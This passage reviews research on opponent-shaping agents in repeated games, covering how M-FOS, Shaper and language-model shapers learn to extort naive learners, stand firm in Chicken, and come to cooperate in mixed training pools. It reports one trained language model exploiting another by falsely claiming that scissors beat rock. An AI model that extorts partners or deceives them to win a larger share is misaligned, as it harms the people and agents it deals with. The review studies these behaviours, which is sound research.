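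In the grid version of the prisoner's dilemma, players collect "cooperate" and "defect" coins, and the mix a player holds sets its probability of cooperating when the two interact. During the first 20 inner episodes, Shaper takes almost all the coins, especially the defect coins. This leaves mostly cooperate coins, so the partner earns reward while holding a cooperative mix and learns to prefer that mix. By the end of the meta-episode, cooperate coins make up about 40% of Shaper's collection and 60% of the partner's, compared with about 10% for two independent learners. Both players earn about four times as much as two naive learners.

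Shaper changes its partner by restricting the partner's choices, so an observer looking only for early cooperation would miss this. Without the calculation in step 2, it is unclear whether Shaper gives up any return in doing so.

### ShapeLLM and the question of resets

In ShapeLLM, the language models choose each move with a single token, such as C or D, and each meta-episode has only five inner episodes. In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper averaged 3.96 per round and the learner 0.10, although always defecting would have guaranteed the learner 1. The shaper's score is higher than any extortion strategy or tit-for-tat could earn. In matching pennies, the shaper averaged 0.99. Garcia Segura and colleagues lowered the learners' learning rate for this game because even two naive learners settled on fixed choices instead of playing randomly. With the lower rate, two naive learners averaged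 close to zero.

These scores come from 100 games that each pair played after training together. Garcia Segura and colleagues don't mention any learning during those games. The most an agent can earn per round against a partner that always cooperates is 4, and the shaper fell only about 0.04 short of that. If it gave up much reward to shape its partner, it must have done so during training.

In the training curves, the shaper cooperates often at first, cuts its cooperation sharply, holds it steady for a while and then slowly reduces it again until exploitation is almost complete. Garcia Segura and colleagues interpret the steady phase as keeping the opponent cooperative. These phases span the whole of training, while the shaper's weights are changing, so they don't show that a trained shaper cooperates early in a meta-episode and exploits its partner later in the same one.

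Garcia Segura and colleagues don't describe resetting the partner between meta-episodes, so a high score could mean only that the shaper has learned to exploit a partner that earlier meta-episodes had already made cooperative. If every meta-episode began with a new learner, a high score would mean that the shaper could get that learner to cooperate within five updates and still gain from it. To tell these apart, a designer can restore the learner's original weights, run one meta-episode with the trained shaper, and measure the shortfall in each of the five inner episodes.

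The researchers varied the partner's starting policy by changing the letters that stood for the two actions. They chose partners whose initial probability of cooperating was about 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25 and trained separate shapers against each. The shapers reduced their cooperation sooner when the partner started out more cooperative. This fits the idea that the shapers cooperate as an investment, because a partner that already cooperates needs less encouragement, but these changes also took place over training.

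In another experiment, similar to the M = 1 control, two agents each maximised their return from a single inner episode, but one also saw a running count of outcomes in that episode. Both averaged 1.00 in the prisoner's dilemma, so the extra information alone did not produce exploitation.

In Chicken, however, the better-informed agent averaged 2.60 and its opponent 1.38, which looked like shaping. The researchers noticed that early play already favoured the better-informed agent. When they changed the letters for the opponent's actions, which changed its starting policy, the result reversed to 1.00 for the better-informed agent and 3.00 for its opponent. A designer should therefore repeat an M = 1 control with several starting policies.

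### When the same investment helps both players

In the stag hunt, investment can leave both players better off. Players get 4 each if they hunt a stag together and 1 each if they both hunt hares. If only one hunts a stag, that player gets nothing and the other gets 3. The presence of a ShapeLLM shaper raised both players' average payoff from 1.30 to 3.96.

If the partner hunts stags with probability q, a player earns an average of 4q per round by hunting stags and 1 + 2q by hunting hares. When q is below 0.5, hunting stags earns 1 − 2q less than hunting hares, or 0.6 less when q is 0.2. A shaper that accepts this loss gives its partner a reason to switch to hunting stags. Once q passes 0.5, hunting stags is the best reply, so the shaper has no reason to betray its partner, even in the last inner episode.

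The early shortfall in the stag hunt can look the same as the one in the prisoner's dilemma, so to tell whether an agent is making itself look exploitable, a designer also has to check the partner's later returns. In the stag hunt, the partner earns almost 4 points, compared with the 1 point it could guarantee by hunting hares. In the prisoner's dilemma, the partners of M-FOS, Shaper and ShapeLLM all earn less than they could guarantee by defecting.

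Changing the objective can remove the exploitation. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation, when M-FOS maximises the average reward of all players in the prisoner's dilemma, it leads every tested partner to full cooperation. With Lu and colleagues' payoffs, each act of cooperation raises the players' combined reward by 1 point, whatever the other player does. For an agent with this objective, defection is therefore now the move that gives up immediate reward. When the agent answers a partner's defection with its own, it is investing in teaching the partner to cooperate.

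## When the agent stands firm at a cost

An agent can also invest by *appearing resolute*, that is, by teaching its partner that it will not give way. In the prisoner's dilemma, it does this through extortion, holding to unequal terms until the partner accepts them. In Chicken, it keeps going straight until the partner swerves. The two games differ most in how much the players lose in a stand-off. Under the payoffs of Lu and colleagues, two players who both hold out get −2 per move in the prisoner's dilemma and −100 in Chicken.

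### The terms an extorter offers

With Lu and colleagues' payoffs, mutual defection is worth −2. If the extorter averages V and the partner W, Press and Dyson's extortion formula becomes

$$V + 2 = \chi\,(W + 2)$$

Meulemans and colleagues give the cooperation probabilities that enforce this relation. For χ = 3, one solution is to always defect after the partner defects, and to cooperate with probability 5/7 after the partner cooperates. This differs from tit-for-tat only in that it responds to cooperation with defection two times in seven, on average.

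A partner that always cooperates with this strategy averages −11/7, or −1.57, while the extorter averages −5/7, or −0.71. Their gains over mutual defection are 3/7 and 9/7, so the extorter gains three times as much as its partner, as the formula requires.

Yielding is still the partner's best reply. Each time it cooperates, it loses 1 point on that move and raises the extorter's chance of cooperating on the next move from 0 to 5/7. The extorter's cooperation is worth 2 points to the partner, so the partner gains 1.43 on average and ends up 0.43 ahead. This is true whatever happened earlier in the game, so a naive learner's gradient always points towards more cooperation.

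Harsher terms would earn the extorter little more. Raising χ from 3 to 10 adds only 0.14 to its average payoff per move and leaves the partner a third as much to gain by yielding. However large χ becomes, the extorter's average stays below −0.5.

### M-FOS against a partner that always finds its best reply

M-FOS profits from a naive learner's slow adaptation as well as from extortion. To separate the two, Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS against a partner that adapts without this delay. The partner sees M-FOS's next policy before the inner episode starts, then takes a thousand gradient steps to find its best reply. M-FOS averaged −0.71 against it.

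Because M-FOS averaged −0.71, its partner could average at most −1.58 in this game, whatever policies the two used. M-FOS therefore gained 1.29 over mutual defection and its partner at most 0.42, a ratio of at least 3. Lu and colleagues also plotted the payoffs that different partner policies would get against M-FOS's policy. The points lie close to a straight line that favours M-FOS, as they would if it were using an extortion strategy.

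M-FOS had averaged −0.51 against the naive learner, so the learner's delay was worth roughly 0.2 points per move. Without the delay, M-FOS fell about 0.2 short of the −0.5 limit for extortion, possibly because when χ is large the partner gains so little by cooperating that even a thousand gradient steps don't bring it to full cooperation.

M-FOS had no information about extortion strategies, which Press and Dyson had published only ten years earlier. The researchers had not expected M-FOS to find one, according to *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of surprising results from machine learning (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026).

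### How closely learned policies fit the formula

Meulemans and colleagues tested the resemblance to extortion across 64 training runs, since a near-straight line in one plot is only suggestive. Each shaper learned a single fixed policy of five probabilities, trained to earn as much as possible while a naive learner adapted to it. The researchers then searched for the extortion strategy closest to the four probabilities that depend on the previous move, and did the same for 64 random policies. The learned policies were close to some extortion strategy, while the random ones were not.

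Meulemans and colleagues did not expect an exact match, for two reasons. Press and Dyson's formula applies to games without discounting, but these shapers trained on discounted returns. The formula also describes only the payoffs between two fixed policies, whereas the shapers earned reward while the learner was still adapting and so had reason to change its behavior quickly.

The family of strategies in the fit includes tit-for-tat, at χ = 1, so a close fit alone doesn't show that a policy is unfair. The evidence of unfairness is that the shapers ended up with higher rewards than the naive learners they trained against. Shapers that began by always defecting also learned to extort, so shapers did not need to start out cooperative to learn it.

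Khan and colleagues found that every shaping method they tested showed extortion-like behaviour against naive learners in matrix games. In the Coin Game, Shaper learned to cooperate about 25% of the time after it had defected and its partner had cooperated. Khan and colleagues suggest that if Shaper never rewarded the partner's cooperation, the partner would probably learn to defect.

### How a partner could refuse

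Like Press and Dyson, Lu and colleagues note that a partner could resist extortion if it knew that the extorter can change its policy. The payoffs at χ = 3 show what each side has at stake:

| Outcome | Extorter's average | Partner's average |
|---|---|---|
| Partner yields | −0.71 | −1.57 |
| Partner refuses and always defects | −2 | −2 |
| Extorter switches to tit-for-tat and both cooperate | −1 | −1 |

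A partner that refuses extortion scores 0.43 less per move than it would by yielding. If the extorter then switches to tit-for-tat, the partner scores 0.57 more per move than it would by yielding. Three inner episodes of tit-for-tat therefore make up for the loss from four inner episodes of refusal.

The extorter needs a longer horizon than its partner to justify holding out. During a stand-off, it earns 1 point per move less than it would by offering equal terms at once. If the partner eventually yields, the extorter earns only 0.29 points per move more than under equal terms, so it needs about 3.5 inner episodes of successful extortion to make up for each inner episode of stand-off. If their horizons are equally long, the partner is better placed to wait. Harsher terms strengthen the partner's position further, because it loses less by refusing them.

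Unlike a naive learner, a partner trained on a cross-episode objective could learn to refuse extortion, but only if its opponents sometimes respond with better terms. Against an extorter with a fixed policy, a partner that refuses loses points in every inner episode and never recovers them. *Outlearning extortioners* studies "unbending" strategies, which are meant for use against extorters that are learning.

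Experiments with people suggest that this distinction affects behaviour. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, people played against computer programs that used either extortion or a generous strategy from the same mathematical family. Extortion earned more than generosity when play was long enough and people knew they faced a computer. More than half of the extortionate programs averaged more than mutual cooperation would have given them. People may have seen little point in punishing a program they didn't expect to change, although the result does not establish that motive.

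### Chicken and the importance of the first policy

In Chicken, Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS separately against each kind of partner and recorded average scores over 100 inner episodes.

Every outcome except a crash adds up to zero across the two players, and a crash adds up to −200. The two average scores therefore reveal how often the players crashed:

$$\text{crash rate} = -\frac{V + W}{200}$$

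| First player | Second player | First player's score | Second player's score | Crash rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-FOS | Naive learner | 0.97 | −1.03 | 0.03% |
| M-FOS, random first policy | LOLA | −0.94 | 0.87 | 0.04% |
| M-FOS, chosen first policy | LOLA | 0.5 | −1.5 | 0.5% |
| LOLA | Naive learner | 0.94 | −0.97 | 0.02% |
| M-FOS | M-FOS | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.01% |
| LOLA | LOLA | −85.96 | −85.96 | 86% |

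The smallest crash rates are rough, because Lu and colleagues rounded the scores to two decimal places.

Both M-FOS and LOLA get a naive learner to swerve almost all the time. When they meet each other, the result depends on which one commits first. After one update against most random policies, LOLA goes straight with high probability. M-FOS normally starts from a random policy, so LOLA is already going straight by the time M-FOS can choose. M-FOS then does best by swerving and averages −0.94.

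When Lu and colleagues let M-FOS learn its first policy instead of starting with a random one, its average score against LOLA rose by 1.44 points per inner episode, to 0.5. Controlling that one inner episode out of 100 therefore gained it 144 points in total. M-MAML, which chooses its first policy and then learns by ordinary gradient steps, scored −0.42 against LOLA, better than M-FOS with a random first policy but worse than M-FOS with a learned one. Comparisons of shapers in Chicken should therefore account for which of them chose their first policy.

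### The price of standing firm

Lu and colleagues don't report how much reward M-FOS gave up to establish that it would not swerve, but their average scores for M-FOS against LOLA allow an estimate.

With a chosen first policy, the crash rate was 0.5%. Over 100 inner episodes, that equals half an inner episode of continuous crashing, so M-FOS loses 50 points. Once LOLA swerves, M-FOS earns +1 per inner episode, which is 1.94 more than the −0.94 it averaged when it gave way. It therefore needs about 26 inner episodes (50/1.94) to recover the loss.

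The estimate depends on when the crashes happened. Suppose M-FOS always goes straight, while LOLA starts with a random policy and goes straight on half its moves in the first inner episode. M-FOS then averages −49.5 in that episode and LOLA −50.5. If LOLA swerves in the remaining 99 inner episodes, M-FOS finishes with an average of 0.495 and LOLA with −1.495, which closely match the reported scores of 0.5 and −1.5. However, crashes spread over a longer period could produce the same averages, and would delay the point of recovery.

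The estimate also assumes that later inner episodes are not discounted. With the outer discount of 0.99 that M-FOS used in PPO training, recovering the loss takes about 30 inner episodes instead of 26. Below a discount of about 0.96, M-FOS never recovers it, no matter how long the meta-episode is.

Another assumption is that the agent would lose the same 50 points by standing firm in a shorter meta-episode. This is reasonable if the whole loss falls in the first inner episode. But M-FOS learned its policy in meta-episodes of 100 inner episodes, and an agent trained with only 20 per meta-episode might learn to give way from the start.

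The score of −0.94 for giving way may also be too favourable, because the scores for random starts appear to leave out the first inner episode. Two players with random policies crash on about a quarter of their moves, so counting that episode would lower each player's average by about 0.25, yet two naive learners, who also start at random, averaged zero. Compared with an agent that plays at random for one inner episode and then gives way, M-FOS loses only about 25 more points by standing firm, and recovers them in about 13 inner episodes.

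Against the naive learner, a crash rate of 0.03% loses M-FOS about 3 points over the 100 inner episodes that Lu and colleagues scored. M-FOS may need very few collisions because the heavy crash penalty pushes the learner strongly towards swerving.

### Chicken with language models

Garcia Segura and colleagues found that language models can also learn to stand firm. In their version of Chicken, a player who goes straight against a swerving partner gets about 3 points per round, and the partner gets about 1. When two naive learners trained together, one ended up going straight and the other swerving in each of ten runs. The player who went straight varied between runs, so both averaged 2.00.

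The ShapeLLM shaper scored higher than its partner in every run, averaging 2.98 per round to the partner's 1.01. Early in training, the shaper sharply reduced its swerving, and the partner then settled into swerving.

In ShapeLLM, the shapers won at Chicken against partners with different starting policies, averaging 3.00, 2.99 and 2.95 against those that initially swerved with probabilities of about 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. Even partners that mostly went straight at first ended up swerving, so a partner's initial willingness to swerve does not explain the shapers' success. The M = 1 control showed that an agent can win for that reason alone.

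These scores come from games played after training, so they show what the shaper gained by standing firm but not what it lost in collisions during training. They aren't enough to calculate a break-even horizon like the one for M-FOS.

### When neither agent yields

Standing firm loses an agent few points against a partner that yields, but many when both agents act as if the other will yield. Two LOLA agents crashed on 86% of their moves, about 170 times as often as LOLA and M-FOS with a chosen first policy. Each lost about 8,600 points to crashes over 100 inner episodes. If one had then yielded, the other would have gained 2 points per inner episode and needed about 4,300 more episodes to recover its loss.

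LOLA fails here because it assumes its partner is a naive learner. A naive learner that had just crashed would move strongly towards swerving, so both agents expect a higher reward from going straight. Lu and colleagues conclude that LOLA probably continues straight whatever its opponent does.

In the prisoner's dilemma, two LOLA agents average −1.09, close to mutual cooperation. A designer who tested LOLA only in that game would see two agents that reciprocate and would not learn that they crash in Chicken. With a longer look-ahead, LOLA agents try to extort each other in the prisoner's dilemma too, but a failed attempt there lowers each agent's score by only about 1 point per move compared with cooperating.

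Shapers with much longer horizons can fail in the same way. Lee and colleagues trained M-FOS and Shaper on their milder version of Chicken, where a crash scores 0 and, if only one player swerves, that player scores 1 and the other scores 4. Each then played 50 inner episodes against a range of partners. Against a naive learner, M-FOS averaged 3.91 and the learner 0.98. When M-FOS and Shaper played each other, they averaged 0.06 and 0.26, which implies that they crashed on about 94% of their moves.

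Shaper and M-FOS would each have earned more by giving way. The naive learner averaged 0.98 against both of them and came second of seven in the tournament with 1.53. Shaper came fifth with 1.35 and M-FOS last with 1.34. Lee and colleagues suggest that the two agents learned mainly to exploit because they had trained only against naive learners.

The results against LOLA are consistent with this. In Lu and colleagues' experiment, M-FOS had trained against LOLA and gave way to it. In Lee and colleagues' tournament, M-FOS faced a version of LOLA it had not trained against, and the two crashed on about 90% of their moves. The comparison is imperfect because this version of LOLA has to estimate its partner's policy from past play, and because the penalty for crashing in the milder game is so small that an agent has much less reason to learn caution.

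Capable agents can avoid crashing when they play each other. Two M-FOS agents that Lu and colleagues trained together averaged −0.01, with almost no crashes. Two copies of Lee and colleagues' DUOS averaged 2.92 in the milder game, close to the 3 points for mutual swerving. DUOS had trained partly against copies of itself, with each copy rewarded for the pair's average score. But that didn't teach it to give way to unfamiliar, aggressive agents, and it averaged only 0.11 against M-FOS and 0.07 against Shaper.

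A shaper's good score against a naive learner therefore doesn't predict what will happen when it meets another agent that stands firm. A designer can find out by pairing the shaper with a copy of itself and with a shaper trained with a different method, then calculating the crash rate from the scores.

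## Choosing the training partners

Shapers trained only against naive learners learn to exploit them, and often do badly against other shapers. Changing the training partners can change this even if the horizon stays the same. Meulemans and colleagues give the clearest comparison, training COALA-PG shapers in a sampled prisoner's dilemma either against naive learners alone or in a mixed pool that also contained other shapers. They kept M, T, B, the number of updates and the optimiser settings the same in both cases. They also tried removing the naive learners from the mixed pool.

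| Training partners | Towards naive learners | Towards other shapers |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learners only | Extortion | Not in training |
| 75% naive learners, 25% other shapers | Extortion | Cooperation |
| Other shapers only | Not in training | No cooperation |

Four shapers trained at the same time in the mixed pool. Each shaper's partner was a naive learner with probability 0.75 and otherwise one of the other three shapers. The shapers received no label for their partner, so they had to work out from its play how to respond to it.

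### How two extorters come to cooperate

To explain these results, Meulemans and colleagues used the exact-return version of the game, where a shaper's policy is five probabilities that stay fixed throughout the meta-episode. They first trained two shapers against naive learners until both had learned extortion. When they then trained the shapers against each other, both policies became cooperative.

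The earlier example of extortion, with an extortion factor of 3, shows why this can happen. Two players who both use that strategy soon end up defecting against each other and earning −2 per move, because the strategy never cooperates after both have defected. Either player would gain by cooperating more, for the same reason that a naive learner does against a fixed extorter. Two extorters that train against each other therefore both learn to cooperate more, whereas a fixed extorter doesn't change.

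A mixed pool combines training against both kinds of partner. If p is the share of naive learners, the shaper's policy φ moves in the direction

$$p\,\nabla_\phi \sum_{m=1}^{M} V(\phi, \psi_m) \;+\; (1-p)\,\nabla_\phi V(\phi, \phi')$$

The first gradient includes the shaper's influence on the naive learner's later policies ψ<sub>m</sub>. The second treats the other shaper's policy φ′ as fixed, because shapers don't update during a meta-episode.

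Training a shaper only against naive learners leads to extortion. Training it only against other shapers can't get two players out of mutual defection, because cooperating with a player that always defects loses 1 point and doesn't change that player's behavior. The shaper also never sees a partner learn to cooperate in response to its rewards. In a pool of both, shapers learn from naive learners to reward cooperation, and then learn from each other that insisting on unequal terms loses reward. Across 32 random seeds, cooperation emerged in the mixed pools but not in the pools of shapers alone.

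### Why defection and tit-for-tat are both unstable in a mixed pool

Suppose every shaper in a mixed pool always defects. One shaper could start cooperating occasionally after moves on which it defected and its partner cooperated. This would not change its payoff against the other shapers, because they never cooperate. It would raise its payoff against naive learners, because rewarding them for cooperating teaches them to cooperate more. Meulemans and colleagues checked the gradient numerically and found that the probability of cooperating after such moves was the only one of the five that training would change. Mutual defection is therefore not an equilibrium if the pool contains any naive learners.

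The researchers then started shapers at about 1% cooperation. The shapers soon learned to influence naive learners but took longer to cooperate with each other, because training against naive learners gives a shaper no reason to open with cooperation. Once the shapers had learned to reward cooperation, opening with it became worthwhile against another shaper, and they switched to full cooperation fairly suddenly.

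Two tit-for-tat players cooperate fully, and in the ordinary repeated game neither can gain by changing strategy. In the mixed pool, however, a shaper can gain with a slightly different policy that teaches naive learners to cooperate faster. The policies that replaced tit-for-tat in training still cooperated fully with each other.

The argument against mutual defection shows that training will move away from it, but not that training will always reach cooperation. A small share of naive learners pushes training away from defection only weakly. Meulemans and colleagues report no sampled-play runs with a share between 0% and 75%, so a designer can't tell from their results how few naive learners would be enough.

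### The learning rule still matters

A good pool can't make up for a training signal that gives too little weight to later episodes. When Meulemans and colleagues trained agents in the same mixed pool with the M-FOS rule for sampled play, the whole group ended up defecting, and the batch-unaware rule failed too.

But one correctly trained shaper can be enough for a pair to cooperate. In another pool, COALA-PG shapers and agents trained with the M-FOS rule each met naive learners and the other type. When the two types met, both averaged 0.85 per move, where mutual cooperation gives 1 and mutual defection gives 0.

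Mixed-pool training also worked in CleanUp-lite. Apples grow only when there are fewer than three patches of dirt, and each inner episode starts with three, so someone has to clean before anyone can eat. COALA-PG shapers from a mixed pool earned more with each other than agents trained with the other rules did. They also divided the cleaning more fairly and zapped each other less. Meulemans and colleagues don't report results for CleanUp-lite shapers trained only with each other, so it is unclear whether the naive learners were necessary in this game.

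### From naive learners to self-play

Lu and colleagues had already obtained cooperation between shapers by changing the pool of partners during training. At first, an M-FOS agent meets only naive learners. Other M-FOS agents then gradually replace them, as the probability of meeting a naive learner falls from 1 to 0. This probability falls slowly enough for the agents to keep playing close to their best against the current mix. The researchers introduced this schedule because when M-FOS agents train against each other from scratch, the results depend heavily on their starting policies.

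In the prisoner's dilemma, two M-FOS agents trained this way averaged −1.01 each, which implies that they cooperated on about 99% of moves. Most of their final policies were close to tit-for-tat. In the Coin Game, two M-FOS agents scored 20.56 points each, compared with 4.25 each for two ordinary PPO learners. The M-FOS pair's combined score of 41.12 was about twice the 19.64 that an M-FOS agent and a PPO learner earned together, so exploiting the learner had reduced the total.

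Meulemans and colleagues say the schedule works by the same mechanism as in their own experiment, where shapers first extort their partners and then come to cooperate when they meet each other. This explanation is plausible, but Lu and colleagues don't report a run without the schedule for comparison.

The schedule, unlike the mixed pool, ends with no naive learners. Lu and colleagues' scores for M-FOS against naive learners come from separate training runs, so they don't show how an agent that has completed the schedule would treat a naive learner. A designer who uses the schedule should test this directly.

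### Shaping a partner within one episode

In all these pools, the naive learners update their weights between inner episodes. Weis and colleagues found that shapers can learn to cooperate without such partners. Their agents played half of their 100-move episodes against the randomly drawn fixed strategies described earlier and half against another learning agent, with no labels identifying the partner. Each agent's objective covered only a single episode.

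The researchers trained agents with A2C, a standard policy-gradient algorithm, and with their own method, *predictive policy improvement* (PPI). In PPI, a network learns to predict how games will unfold, including the agent's own moves. The agent then simulates the next 15 moves and favours actions that lead to higher rewards. With both methods, the learning agents came to cooperate with each other across ten random seeds.

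Playing against the fixed strategies requires an agent to adapt, and this adaptation takes the place of a naive learner's weight updates. If an agent gives up reward on move 5 to influence its partner and recovers it by move 50 in the same episode, an objective covering one episode already includes the gain.

Weis and colleagues tested this explanation in three steps:

1. They trained an agent against fixed strategies alone. Within an episode, it identified its partner's strategy and moved to the best reply.
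2. They froze this agent and trained a new one against it, which learned extortion, as described earlier. The new agent averaged about 0.9 per move with PPI and about 1.25 with A2C. Mutual cooperation pays 1.
3. They trained two of these extorting agents against each other. Each agent's attempts at extortion led the other to cooperate more during the episode, and weight updates then reinforced this cooperation.

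Partway through training, the agents in the mixed pool showed the same pattern. They began each episode by trying to extort each other and cooperated more as the episode went on. They mostly defected when they identified their partner as a fixed strategy that did not reciprocate.

Two changes to the mixed pool each led to mutual defection. In one, the researchers told the agent at the start who its partner was, giving it the strategy's probabilities if the partner was fixed or a flag if the partner was a learning agent. The agent then didn't need to learn about its partner from play, so the partner had much less opportunity to influence it. A designer who adds identity labels to make training easier might accidentally remove the conditions for cooperation.

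In the other test, they removed the fixed strategies. For PPI, they also changed the pretraining data, so this test doesn't isolate the effect of the pool. The A2C agents had no pretraining and still ended up defecting, which is cleaner evidence that the fixed strategies were necessary.

A2C was less reliable in step 3. The two extorting agents first moved towards cooperation, but with some of the five random seeds they later returned to defection, which Weis and colleagues attribute to unstable training. A2C did reach cooperation in the full mixed pool, perhaps because the agents still had to adapt to the fixed strategies. However, the researchers also used different optimiser settings there.

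These results show that the earlier test for investment is incomplete, because retraining with M = 1 would not remove an investment that produces its gains within one inner episode. If the partner has memory, a designer should also plot both players' rewards move by move and check whether early losses lead to later gains.

### A route to cooperation, or extortion kept in check

Strong evidence supports using cross-episode objectives to get agents to cooperate. Meulemans and colleagues' shapers learned to cooperate even though each maximised only its own reward and had no access to its partner's parameters. Agents that started out defecting also learned to cooperate. Weis and colleagues obtained similar results with ordinary reinforcement learning and a varied set of partners, which suggests that cooperation may not need specialised algorithms. Even naive learners can benefit, as they did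 in CleanUp-lite.

The same experiments can also be read less favourably: the objective teaches extortion, and only the right pool limits it. The mixed-pool shapers cooperated with each other but kept extorting naive learners. The pool didn't remove the incentive to extort, and the shapers needed that incentive to escape mutual defection. With easier partners, cooperation can disappear. By the end of training, the language-model shapers of Garcia Segura and colleagues cooperated less with partners that had started more cooperative. Meulemans and colleagues also expect that COALA-PG would learn to extort LOLA agents, because LOLA agents update during the meta-episode just as naive learners do.

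Both interpretations fit the results, and which one matters more depends on the partners the agent will meet after training. The objective rewards an agent for influencing how its partner learns, whether or not the partner benefits. Shapers that can't easily exploit each other tend to settle on equal terms, while a partner that adapts quickly and treats the shaper as fixed is likely to get a worse deal. An average score over the pool can hide this difference, so a designer should report results separately by partner type.

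### More than two players

Souly and colleagues extended Shaper to games with three to five players. All players take part at once, so the proportion of shapers here means their share of the players in one game, not how often a shaper meets another in training.

A single shaper among naive learners usually raised the group's total reward above what naive learners achieved alone, but this advantage shrank as the number of players grew. The shaper also exploited the others in every three-player game. The effect of adding more shapers depended on how many players had to cooperate:

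| Game | What cooperation requires | Effect of more shapers on total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Each cooperator loses 1 point and gives every other player 2 | Highest with about a third shapers, lower when they are the majority |
| Snowdrift | One player clearing the snow is enough, and those who help share the cost | Increases |
| Stag hunt | At least half the players must hunt the stag | No improvement |
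| Tragedy of the commons | Enough players must pay to preserve a shared resource | No improvement |

Souly and colleagues attribute the fall in the prisoner's dilemma to the shapers exploiting the remaining naive learners too much. The figure of a third is rough, because with three to five players it means one or two shapers. In Snowdrift, extra shapers helped because they could more easily leave the work to a naive learner, so a higher total reward doesn't show that the players shared the benefits fairly.

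Two shapers did coordinate in the three-player versions of the stag hunt and the commons game, with one cooperating and the other defecting. Shapers failed to coordinate when there were more players or more shapers. The difficulty doesn't depend only on the number of players. The commons game requires three cooperators with either four or five players, so if everyone chose at random, enough would cooperate 31% of the time with four players and 50% with five.

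These shapers also evolved as groups rather than as independent competitors. Each shaper played only with others from its own group, and the optimiser kept the most successful groups. Even with this advantage, the shapers often failed to coordinate. The results are weak evidence of how separately trained shapers would behave in the same game.

### Language models that reciprocate

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2025), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, introduced a simpler form of shaping that changes how strongly training reinforces each move. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, adapted it to language models in games of ten rounds. Let A<sub>t</sub> be the agent's *advantage* at round t, meaning how much better its move turned out for it than expected, and let A′<sub>t</sub> be the partner's. Training reinforces the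 move in proportion to

$$A_t + \beta\gamma A'_t \sum_{k<t}\gamma^{t-k}A_k$$

where β sets the strength of the added term and γ is a discount factor. If the agent has done well in recent rounds, the sum is positive and training favours moves that help the partner. If it has done badly, training favours moves that hurt the partner. The method therefore encourages the agent to reciprocate within one game, without a cross-episode objective. It needs the partner's advantages during training but not afterwards.

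Piche and colleagues also varied the training partners. The agent played an earlier version of itself in half the games and its current version in the rest. They tested two-player versions of three games. The first was the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gets 3 points for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. In *Split No-Comm*, the players divide items whose values they both know. In *Trust-and-Split*, they divide coins, and each has to exchange messages to find out how much the other player values them. The table gives average rewards per round when the agents play each other.

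| Training | Prisoner's dilemma | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.96 | 111.4 | 41.3 |
| Without earlier versions | 2.84 | 82.7 | 42.1 |
| Without the added term | 1.0 | 83.5 | 29.0 |
| Greedy play, for comparison | 1.0 | 82.5 | 27.5 |

Without the added term, the agents became greedy in all three games, even though they still trained against earlier versions of themselves. Ordinary reinforcement learning also made models from several families greedy. Varying the partners this way made a large difference only in Split No-Comm.

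To test whether the trained agents could resist exploitation, Piche and colleagues froze them and trained a new model against them in Trust-and-Split with ordinary reinforcement learning. The new model learned to cooperate. Another new model, trained the same way against OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B set to low reasoning effort, began to exploit it after about 50 training steps, sometimes by falsely claiming that scissors beat rock, which would have entitled the new model to more coins.

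Cooperation is also the best reply to an extorter, so this test alone doesn't show that the trained agents offered fair terms. Their results against unconditional cooperators are mixed. In Split No-Comm, the trained agents averaged 134.0 and the cooperators 102.7, although full cooperation would have given each about 128. In Trust-and-Split, the scores were 44.9 and 37.1, but they varied so much between runs that the gap is uncertain. Against players that always demanded everything, the trained agents lost little, averaging 82.0 in Split No-Comm, compared with 68.3 for unconditional cooperators.

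Two of the eight training runs failed, ending in greedy play. When Piche and colleagues tried the method on a different model, Olmo 3 7B, all three runs broke down into malformed output. All the successful runs used Qwen 2.5 models.

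## Testing whether the investment carries over to new partners

An investment can carry over to new partners in two ways. First, the shaper may have learned a habit of investing that also works on partners it has never met. This habit is part of the shaper's weights, so it carries into every encounter. Second, the standing the shaper earned with one partner may affect how another partner treats it. That standing is initially limited to the first partner, so it needs a channel to reach others, such as a record that new partners can read, an identity that links the shaper to its record, or parameters that the partners share.

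When M-FOS exploits a fresh partner in each new meta-episode, only its habit of investing in partners has carried over. Scores alone don't prove that it did, so designers should also measure how much reward the agent gives up with the new partner. Most published tests report only scores.

### New learners of the same kind

The smallest change from training is a partner that differs only in its starting weights. Shaper trains against such partners, so a fresh learner in the evaluation comes from the same distribution as those in training. Khan and colleagues froze their trained agents and tested them against such learners, using 100 random seeds. The table gives rewards per inner episode in the grid version of the prisoner's dilemma.

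| Agent | Agent's mean | Partner's mean | Agent's median | Partner's median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaper | 22.44 | 21.49 | 22.29 | 21.99 |
| Good Shepherd | 16.16 | 24.35 | 15.24 | 6.84 |
| M-FOS, evolution strategies | 15.49 | 23.88 | 10.47 | 25.50 |
| M-FOS, PPO | 7.42 | 7.28 | 7.39 | 7.29 |
| Naive learner | 5.56 | 5.56 | 6.03 | 5.07 |

Shaper's influence extends to new learners of this kind. Its means and medians are close, so a few unusual partners don't explain the result.

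The figures for the Good Shepherd and for M-FOS with evolution strategies are less reliable. The Good Shepherd's partners have a mean of 24.35 and a median of 6.84, yet Khan and colleagues give a standard deviation of 0.83. A mean and a median cannot be more than one standard deviation apart, so at least one of these figures must be wrong or mislabelled.

In the original evaluation of *The Good Shepherd*, Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022) trained one fixed policy for each of 12 two-player games, then measured its return while a new learner made 50 updates against it. In the prisoner's dilemma, the trained policy did better than all the simple rules they compared it with, including tit-for-tat and unconditional selfishness. In the other 11 games, it only matched the best simple rule. A designer should include simple rules like these in a transfer test, because a good score against a new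 learner is less impressive if a hand-written rule scores as well.

Khan and colleagues also ran a longer evaluation in which play continued until rewards settled, which took 5,000 inner episodes in the Coin Game. Shaper's reward was higher than in the standard evaluation (5.21 versus 4.63), and its partner's was lower (−4.84 versus −3.35). The extra experience therefore didn't help the partner avoid being exploited, although results in this game partly reflect Shaper's skill at reaching coins.

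A natural next step would be to test with partners that learn faster or slower. Khan and colleagues suggest that memory across inner episodes lets a shaper adapt when its partner's learning rate changes, but their listed settings include only one learning rate per game. Whether an investment earns back the reward it gives up depends heavily on how fast the partner learns, so a habit that works at one rate could lose reward at another.

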